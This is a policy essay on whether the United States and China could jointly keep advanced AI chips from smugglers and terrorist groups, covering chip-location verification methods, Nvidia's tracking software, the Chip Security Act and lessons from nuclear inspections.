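In one of these cases, China openly suspended cooperation for 15 months over an unrelated dispute, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Washington also linked separate issues when it listed the police institute over Xinjiang. Still, the two governments have kept up some contact between drug investigators through an intelligence exchange they set up in 2002, which held its eleventh meeting in February 2026. Eleven meetings in 24 years is not many, but the officials did not have to start again each time relations improved.

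Beijing can no longer easily claim that it lacks the means to police exports, though most of its effort goes to protecting China's own supplies and technology. Reuters found that China introduced or expanded export control measures 29 times after passing its Export Control Law in October 2020, compared with six times in the previous five years (*As Trump reins in China tech curbs*, The Business Times). The 2026 civil service examination offered 45 posts at the Ministry of Commerce that could involve export controls, up from 11 in 2023. In October 2026 the ministry and the customs service revised the procedure for holding suspicious dual-use shipments, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

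American requests about chips would be harder for China to grant than requests about drugs. Fentanyl precursors are Chinese products, and China could require permits for them under its own law without recognising an American one. Beijing has refused to enforce American controls on chips bound for Russia, and it would also refuse a request to stop Nvidia chips from reaching a Russian company. A request to stop Huawei chips from reaching a criminal gang would be much closer to the fentanyl case.

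## How could anyone check where a chip is?

Anyone who wants to stop diversion has to find out whether chips are still where their owners claim. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that export officials had no accurate and reliable way to learn where chips were running.

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. Six are for locating chips, and four are for checking who uses them and for what. BIS could do the work itself, leave it to exporters or accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings for the six location methods, with the main cost and weakness of each.

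| Method | Difficulty of evading it | Intrusiveness | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | None | Staff time | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Travel and trained inspectors | Staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Some, mainly at installation | Secure cameras | Faked video |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Some | Time of auditors and local staff | Staged or faked video |
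| Return of random chips | High | Some | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Needs a good registry |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | None | Servers in many places | Works only on connected chips |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. "High" seems generous for on-site inspection, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald also assume that the evaders are state-linked buyers, companies using fronts, or brokers, so the ratings don't cover a terrorist group that wants eight chips.

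### A record to check against

An inspector who counts 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre learns little without knowing how many there should be. BIS knows from licence applications and export filings how many chips a company has received, but not how many it still has. BIS generally doesn't require buyers to keep inventories, though some preapproved data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

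Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a central registry listing each chip's serial number and owner. For location checks, it would also have to list the site where the owner keeps the chip. Officials could then look for contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same serial number. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most included a registry of this kind.

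The registry would be hard to keep up to date. Nvidia and the server builders could supply serial numbers when they ship, but later resales happen abroad, often between small companies. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. Even without a full registry, an inspector can sometimes see that a building is much too small for the chips its owner has bought.

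### Following the paperwork

An auditor can trace chips by picking a random sample and following each chip's paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first compares the export licence with the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's end-user statement, looking for differences in names, quantities or destinations. The auditor then compares these papers with the carrier's tracking data, the shipment's transport document and the receiving warehouse's records.

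Checking documents is cheap because language models could do much of the reading and nobody has to enter a data centre. But a buyer who lies to the supplier can also forge a warehouse receipt. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the method to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because later resales abroad are hard to trace. Smugglers who buy from a small reseller would escape it.

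### Inspectors and cameras

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its licence, its inventory, a plan of its server racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors choose serial numbers at random and look for those chips. They photograph what they find, record the time and place, and report any discrepancies.

After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone who meets them, test whether the servers work and check the labels for tampering. Attestation is a stronger test because it relies on a secret key built into the chip, rather than a label that a smuggler can move to another machine. Inspectors switch on the chip and have it use the key to prove its identity.

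Inspections are expensive, and they are the most intrusive method because inspectors walk through a company's data centre and read its records. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. BIS has few officers abroad, so it could not visit every buyer.

Monitoring chips by video is cheaper. The IAEA monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal any tampering, and United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For chips, an auditor could use cameras that each sign their footage with their own cryptographic key, to prove which camera recorded it. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record anyone who interfered with it.

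The main danger is that somebody replaces the video with footage generated by AI. Laser scanners that detect movement around the servers would give the auditor a second source of evidence, so a cheat would have to fake both at once. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Even genuine video may not distinguish a working server from a good dummy, so attestation would be useful too.

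A more basic limit of inspections is that even a perfect inspection of one data centre doesn't reveal a second one that nobody has declared. The IAEA discovered this problem in Iraq, where its inspectors had concentrated on the nuclear facilities they knew about and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities.

### Sending chips back

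Officials could ask owners to send in some of their chips instead of inspecting them on site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Owners would have to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send a chip secretly from another country. Staff would check each chip and return it. Investigators would follow up if a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived.

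The deadline has to be short, because a smuggler given a month's notice could bring a chip back from China. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

They argue that the requests would hardly burden data centres, which already remove faulty chips. In one American fleet of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. BIS could also lend owners replacement chips while it had theirs. The burden depends on how many chips BIS requests. At that fleet's rate, operators of a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year. Another 59 requests would add about 1 per cent to that work, but 4,000 would nearly double it.

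### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation signals are weak inside buildings, and AI chips have no receivers for them, so researchers have concentrated on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. The think tank IAPS judged this the most promising approach in a 2024 report.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose that a server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to a chip and receives the reply *t* milliseconds later. In that time the signal can have travelled at most 200*t* kilometres. It had to go there and back, so the chip can't be more than half that distance away:

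maximum distance ≈ (200 × *t*) ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

For example, the registry might list a chip as being in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore might get the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 400 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The test rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China.

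The 400-kilometre circle also includes Singapore and part of Indonesia, so a chip inside it isn't necessarily in Johor. A landmark server closer to the data centre could narrow the area. If it got a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of the server.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to produce its reply. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor with a poor connection. Officials would have to investigate further before accusing the owner.

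The method also needs attestation. Without it, any computer in Johor could answer quickly in place of the missing chip. The landmark server therefore sends a new random number each time. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server checks that the signature belongs to the right chip. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare the reply in advance and leave it on another machine. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald explaining that officials can use the delay to rule out that the chip is farther away than it should be. It adds that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

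Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could delay replies to hide a chip's location, use unusually fast connections to make it seem closer, or take over a landmark server. Smugglers who extracted the secret keys could also defeat the method. Officials can allow for fast connections by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The limit would then be 150*t* kilometres, and the chip in the example would be within 600 kilometres of Singapore, still far from China. Officials can also put more landmark servers near high-risk countries and compare the results with the registry.

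Checking chips' locations would cost little for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS estimated that setting up a software-only version and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million in total. The higher figure presumably covers a larger network of servers. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million chips, would be $12.50 per chip annually, compared with a price of about $31,000 for a single H100.

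Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods. Landmark servers would routinely check connected chips, an auditor would request a video tour if something looked wrong, and inspectors would travel only to the most suspicious sites.

### How many checks are enough?

A landmark server can question every connected chip, but inspections and returns cost time and money for each one. Officials would have to rely on random samples. If a share *f* of the chips in the registry is missing, one random check has a probability of *f* of picking a missing chip and 1 − *f* of picking one that is still there. The probability that *n* checks all fail to pick a missing chip is therefore about:

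(1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the probability of finding none must be 0.05 or less. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, this takes at least 59 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share, and in a large registry it hardly depends on the total number of chips. The table gives the results for a registry of a million chips.

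| Missing chips | Share missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 750 | 0.075% | about 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.0008% | about 312,000 |

(The formula would give about 374,000 for the last row. The true number is smaller because officials would not check the same chip twice.)

Random sampling is good at finding bulk diversion. If the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites had really gone to China, checking seven chosen at random from the list of 136,000 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But if only eight chips in a million were missing, a similar chance of finding at least one would require checking nearly a third of the million.

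These numbers hold only if every check works. If inspectors recognise only half of the missing chips, perhaps because of good replicas, they need 119 checks instead of 59 when 5 per cent of chips are missing. False alarms are also a problem. If 1 per cent of honest owners miss the deadline because of a holiday or a courier's mistake, about 40 of 4,000 requests would fail for innocent reasons and about three because the chip was missing.

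Officials can do better by concentrating on suspicious buyers. If 750 chips had disappeared from a site that should hold 10,000, officials would need only 39 checks there. This works less well against a small group. A front company that bought eight chips and passed them on would fail the first check, but officials would have to find it among thousands of other small customers.

### Chips that never answer

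None of these methods follows a chip in transit. Its key can't help while the chip is in a crate without power, and its papers only record where it is supposed to go. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the delay method would miss a diversion before installation. This gap matters a great deal because many smugglers move the servers on before anyone has used them. A registry with an expected installation date would help, because officials could ask about any chip that had not reported by then, although it could already be running in China.

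A chip that is switched off or disconnected also sends no reply. It may be broken, in storage or in another country, and the delay method can't show which. Officials would have to require owners to explain long gaps in replies and then ask for some of the chips back. A criminal group running a downloaded model on its own server has no reason to connect to a landmark server.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory, because few companies make advanced chips or the memory and packaging they need. Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, but estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the largest possible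 hidden cluster, and don't claim that rogue actors have these chips.

Satellite images can help find the larger sites. About 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, and removing the heat normally takes big cooling towers or water-cooled machinery that looks out of place beside a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The sample is small, and they note that their 10,000-chip limit depends on that single analysis.

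A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records help little at that size, because millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. A site with 750 H100s, the number at which the new American rental rule applies, would therefore be hard to find from outside, and one with eight would be practically invisible. An owner who tries to hide a site might keep even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s from being noticed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

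These limits apply mainly to finding an unknown site. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research suggests, and an informant may know exactly where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

### What Nvidia's software can do

Nvidia has built software that estimates which country a chip is in. The software is optional and customers install it on their own machines, according to TechInformed, which cites a December 2025 Reuters report. It calculates an approximate location from how long the chips take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could identify the country but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

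The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia offers it free to data centres, mainly to help them spot overheated, faulty or idle chips. It also uses attestation to detect tampering. The chip produces signed measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values every day. The program on the customer's machine can read data but not change settings, and Nvidia has published its source code.

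Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The program can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but can't confirm those chips' identity in the same way. Its strongest check therefore doesn't cover many of the chips smugglers have already moved. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that this limit comes from the program rather than the chips.

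On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the products were still where they should be.

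Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. The new requirement should raise that number, but it doesn't mention front companies that claim to buy chips for their own use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who don't comply. Estimating which country a chip is in is also of limited use against a rogue actor inside a permitted country, since the chip never has to cross a border.

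### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require some of these checks. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Exporters of advanced AI chips would have to have a way to verify the chips' location. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

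The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to check a chip's location: regular on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and messages timed by a landmark server. It would also let the Commerce Secretary accept other methods. Some exporters might therefore comply without timing a chip's reply. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Infobae, timed signals would be the hardest method to evade, and a Georgetown University research centre concluded in September 2026 that they would also be the cheapest.

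The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster admits they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's own software is better evidence that at least approximate tracking is feasible.

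Critics also fear that a feature for tracking chips could give hackers a new way in. In *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares such a feature to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone used that chip. The Center also says that nobody has tested location methods at scale and that evaders could fool them.

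In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause stating that the bill should not be read as requiring a "kill switch", which could disable a chip remotely. The fund describes this as a ban on kill switches, but the quoted text only means that the bill doesn't require one. It also leaves open whether the tracking software would be secure.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, which would take much more research to develop. But it argues that software would still deter large smuggling operations, because they would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. This is a good argument for using the bill against bulk diversion to China. It applies much less to a buyer of eight chips, who has far less to falsify and could keep them offline.

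The Chip Security Act's chances improved sharply in late 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, people familiar with the matter told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law in early December because Congress still had to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century.

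If the bill passes, officials will learn more about where exported chips are, but they won't gain the power to switch off stolen ones. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify that it has a licence before it can connect.

### Checking the customer

A chip in Malaysia can answer every landmark server correctly while someone on another continent is using it. To find out who that is, officials have to check the customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers make more thorough know-your-customer checks in high-risk cases. A seller would ask for the buyer's registration number, owners, shareholders, directors, data centre addresses and intended use. It would compare the names with BIS and Treasury lists, and use commercial databases to look for hidden links to listed companies.

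Such checks need no access to the customer's premises, and Avellar and Grunewald rate them as moderately effective. They depend on how complete the databases are, and a new front company may not have left any traces. They also happen before the sale, so they cannot detect a later change of owner. Independent auditors could confirm that sellers had made the checks, and BIS could compare the sellers' reports with shipping records to find customers the sellers omitted.

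Sellers can also check whether an order makes sense for the buyer's business. If a small biology laboratory wants an unusual amount of computing power, for instance, the seller should find out why. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as weak, because a capable group can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order.

Cloud companies have better information because they keep dealing with the customer after the sale. An auditor could use their billing records and logs to estimate how much computing each customer has used. By the formula used earlier for 750 chips, a customer who rented 100 H100s for 30 days and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed would have used about 10²³ operations. Such an estimate is useful for enforcing a limit on training, but the auditor couldn't tell from it what the customer was working on.

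Avellar and Grunewald consider the audits moderately effective and more intrusive than checks on public records. Customers could avoid a limit by dividing their work among several providers, so cloud companies would need to share warnings, as banks do about fraud. Avellar and Grunewald would audit only customers above a certain size. But they concede that work on weapons of mass destruction may not need an exceptional amount of computing power, so a small group could escape the audits.

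## Could each government trust the other's checks?

An officer can learn something about a chip by timing its reply. If the United States and China each promised to keep chips from rogue actors, each would also have to judge whether the other was keeping its promise, often from evidence the other had collected.

### Missing chips, effort and motive

Suppose 500 servers disappear from a data centre in China and turn up in North Korea. A registry with location checks and inspections could help American officials discover the loss. These officials would also want to know whether the Chinese government had been trying to prevent such losses, and whether this one was due to negligence or policy.

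Each government could see some of the other's efforts, such as passing laws, inspecting cargo, answering requests to trace a shipment and prosecuting smugglers. But a government can stage some of this, and its partner may misread the rest. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested alleged members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' computers and demanded ransoms, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later and the cooperation ended. Outsiders could not tell whether the arrests were the start of a serious policy or a gesture during a crisis.

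Motive is even harder to establish, especially when private traders work closely with a state. A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad, had run a Pakistani government laboratory. In February 2004 he confessed on television and said he had acted without authority. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question him directly. People still dispute how much the army knew. A Chinese broker with customers in the defence industry would raise the same difficulty, because the servers would be missing whether an official had overlooked them, taken a bribe or followed orders.

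Beijing would have similar trouble interpreting American failures. Auditors with access to BIS's files blamed poor supervision for the 99 end-use checks it had left open, but a Chinese official without that access might suspect that BIS had left them open on purpose. The November chip rule requires American officials to judge which other countries tolerate evasion, which is difficult because a government must know about evasion to tolerate it, and outsiders seldom have proof of what it knew.

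The two governments could avoid part of this problem by promising specific actions, such as having a ministry answer a tracing request within 30 days. Both can check whether the ministry met that deadline, whatever the reason for a delay.

### The dispute over the H20

Beijing's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip shows how quickly a proposal to track chips can cause distrust. Nvidia designed the chip to meet American rules on sales to China, and it has about 15 per cent of the H100's rated computing power. Washington blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

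On 31 July, about two weeks after that reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors, which are hidden ways into a device, and to submit evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The regulator identified no flaw in the H20 itself.

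The American proposals were real. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended using location features to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". China's Ministry of State Security had warned on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might build back doors into chips, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese products.

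The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law. Any fine that followed would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal security review would have been much more serious. The regulator opened one on the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of important infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

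Nvidia denied the accusation the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. The company maintains that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could use them too. It compares a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone. Nvidia was answering Washington as well as Beijing, since some American policymakers wanted kill switches.

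Nvidia could not easily prove its denial. Ansari describes a proposed security block that would stop a chip from working without a valid licence and would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the block would take up about one two-millionth of the chip. A Chinese laboratory that found nothing suspicious in an H20 still could not be sure that nothing was hidden in it.

The dispute soon affected sales. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Reuters reported the same week that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch diversion to China. Those trackers were separate from the chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. Nvidia then asked some suppliers to pause work on the H20. In September, the Chinese regulator reportedly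 told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and the customs campaign described earlier followed.

By January 2026 Beijing had become more flexible, letting three of China's largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. If Chinese officials had been convinced that Nvidia's chips contained kill switches, they would have had little reason to approve the H200. Their suspicion may have been real and also useful for promoting Huawei. Geopolitechs notes that scepticism about the H20 grew in China after two members of Trump's cabinet said publicly that selling it could curb Huawei's growth.

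Nvidia blurred its distinction between optional and compulsory tracking in November 2026, when it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have 180 days to put location requirements in place, according to Legis1. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House's China committee praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". Chinese officials can see that the bill is directed at China because its supporters say so openly.

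### Tracking or surveillance?

A location check can reveal a lot even if it never reads the data on a chip. A government that received the replies of every chip in another country would know how many chips each site had, when new ones arrived and when many went offline. Over a year it could see how fast a company or an army was adding chips, and in a war it could use the locations to choose targets.

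Chinese officials would also worry about who could change the tracker. The manufacturer can update a chip's firmware, and an update could make a program that only reports location do more. Scher and colleagues suggest combining location tracking with essential security patches, so that owners have a reason to install it. This makes sense for owners who want to hide their chips, but it would force a Chinese hospital to choose between installing an American tracker and leaving its servers open to hackers.

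Americans would object just as strongly to the reverse arrangement. The United States has restricted Huawei equipment in its telephone networks because it fears Beijing could use the equipment to spy, so it would be unlikely to let Huawei software send reports from American data centres.

Even a simple location check depends on trust in the manufacturer, which could keep a copy of each chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. Beijing would have to trust Nvidia not to give copies to American intelligence, and Washington would have to trust Huawei not to give copies to Chinese intelligence.

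Asking less precise questions would reduce the exposure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a chip can confirm its general location without giving an address. For a deal on rogue actors, it might be enough to know that a chip was somewhere in China and not in North Korea. That would keep the address of a military data centre secret, but Chinese authorities would have to find out who inside China was using the chip.

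### Weaker opponents, smaller quantities

A government has far more ways to defeat a tracker than a private smuggler does. It can pay a laboratory to extract keys, order a manufacturer to help, and keep its own inspectors away from certain buildings. Scher and colleagues expect firmware tracking to be particularly effective against non-state actors but "not robust against determined nation-state adversaries". The method has limits against smugglers too, because current chips would need an update that owners can refuse to install.

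Ansari also distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states, and thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. The IAEA's seals work in much the same way. They don't stop a government from opening a container, but they show that somebody opened it. The risk of being caught tampering with chips may deter a government with a reputation to protect, but it wouldn't deter a terrorist group that already has the chips.

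The two governments could therefore accept weaker protection against deception in an agreement limited to non-state actors, since neither would have much reason to cheat. Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, for example, relies mainly on laws and written reports. The exception is a group that a state secretly supports or tolerates, such as an allied militia or a gang of hackers, because it would again be hard to tell whether the state's failure to stop the group was negligence or policy.

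Checks against small groups must find far fewer chips than checks against governments. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million leading AI chips to China without tracing them to a particular company. A secret state programme that diverted 5 per cent of those would have 56,000 chips, and a check that missed a few hundred could still expose it. A terrorist group might need only eight, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

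The best tools for small clusters belong mostly to the police of the country where the chips are. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate the methods for finding a cluster of about 100 H100s, both for the home government and for foreign verifiers:

| Method | Home government | Foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful | Very useful |
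| Supply chain records | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Tracking by firmware | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Sting operations | Very useful | Not useful |
| Satellites and power records | Not useful | Not useful |

These are the researchers' own estimates, and they assume a treaty that gives inspectors wide access. The largest difference is in sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. American agents could not lawfully run one in Shenzhen without China's permission, which Beijing would be very unlikely to give. Washington would have to rely on the Chinese police to pursue small dealers and could check only whether the police seemed to be doing so.

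### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Either government could accurately report every chip on its list but leave other chips off, as Iraq did with its nuclear facilities before 1991. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared the fuel for its research reactors. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the fuel and found that it matched the records.

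The secret programme that the inspectors missed was meant to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq expanded it after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, and did some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha itself. American intelligence also missed much of the programme.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The IAEA later drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which countries give it more information and let it visit more places. IAEA inspectors can also swab surfaces for traces of uranium, but chips leave no comparable traces in a building once they have been removed.

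Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of an AI agreement to fail. Epoch AI knew who owned most leading AI chips but knew the locations of only 15 per cent, or about three million chips. It was looking only for large sites, and governments have better sources. Still, a government could know that a Chinese cloud company owns 200,000 chips without knowing which buildings they are in.

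The lesson of Iraq applies most to an agreement that limits what governments themselves may do. A deal about terrorists would not require Washington and Beijing to declare their own military chips, so hiding them would not break it. But undeclared stocks would still matter, because nobody outside would notice if a corrupt officer sold some of the chips.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government made the opposite mistake. It insisted that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of this, and they were right. A country can't easily prove that it has no secret site, and a government that already distrusts it may take a clean inspection as proof that the site is well hidden.

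### Chips that no American registry would include

Nvidia could give BIS the serial numbers of its chips, but Huawei would have no reason to do the same for its Ascend chips. An American registry could therefore cover one part of the market quite accurately but miss the part that Beijing controls. Only Chinese officials would be well placed to notice a rogue actor buying Ascend chips.

Public evidence from 2025 suggests that Huawei was exporting few of these chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. In May a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project using 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government soon distanced itself from the statement, and Huawei said it had sold none there. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered small numbers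 of an older Ascend chip to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but no deal was final. Exports may have grown since then as production increased, and a private resale of a dozen chips would not show up in any of these reports.

Scarcity was probably the main safeguard, since Chinese companies wanted more chips than Huawei could make. That safeguard would weaken as production caught up with demand. Chinese systems are also large enough to matter. Scher and colleagues list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, among the systems their treaty would cover. Its rated speed is about that of 300 H100s, so three CloudMatrix systems exceed the computing-power threshold of the new American rental rule.

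Tracking Huawei's Ascend chips from the factory would require China to disclose how many it makes. Beijing has good reason to keep that number secret, because American officials use estimates of Huawei's output when they decide which Nvidia chips to let China buy. A high figure could lead Washington to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and a low one would reveal how badly China needs American supplies.

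Manufacturers can be deceived too. In 2024 researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend product, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had apparently supplied the chips to a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. A registry that started at the factory would have recorded those chips under the wrong customer.

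### What an inspection could expose

An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might learn how the company cools and connects its machines and who its customers are, or might leave a listening device behind. Chinese inspectors in a Virginia data centre would cause the same alarm. Asking to see a particular warehouse can also reveal a secret, because it suggests that an intelligence agency has a source there.

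How much inspectors need to see depends on the promise they are checking. For an agreement against diverting chips, they need only count the chips, read their serial numbers and check that they work. To confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, they need to know what the chips are calculating, and those calculations contain the most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if governments granted access. Checking what the chips are used for might mean rerunning part of a company's work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

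Arms control treaties have ways to protect secrets during inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar precaution in the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to photograph one another's territory from the air. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or provide its own aircraft.

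However, a right to inspect may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever used this right. Using it means publicly accusing another government of cheating, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The United States and China would probably be even more reluctant to demand an inspection over a few missing servers.

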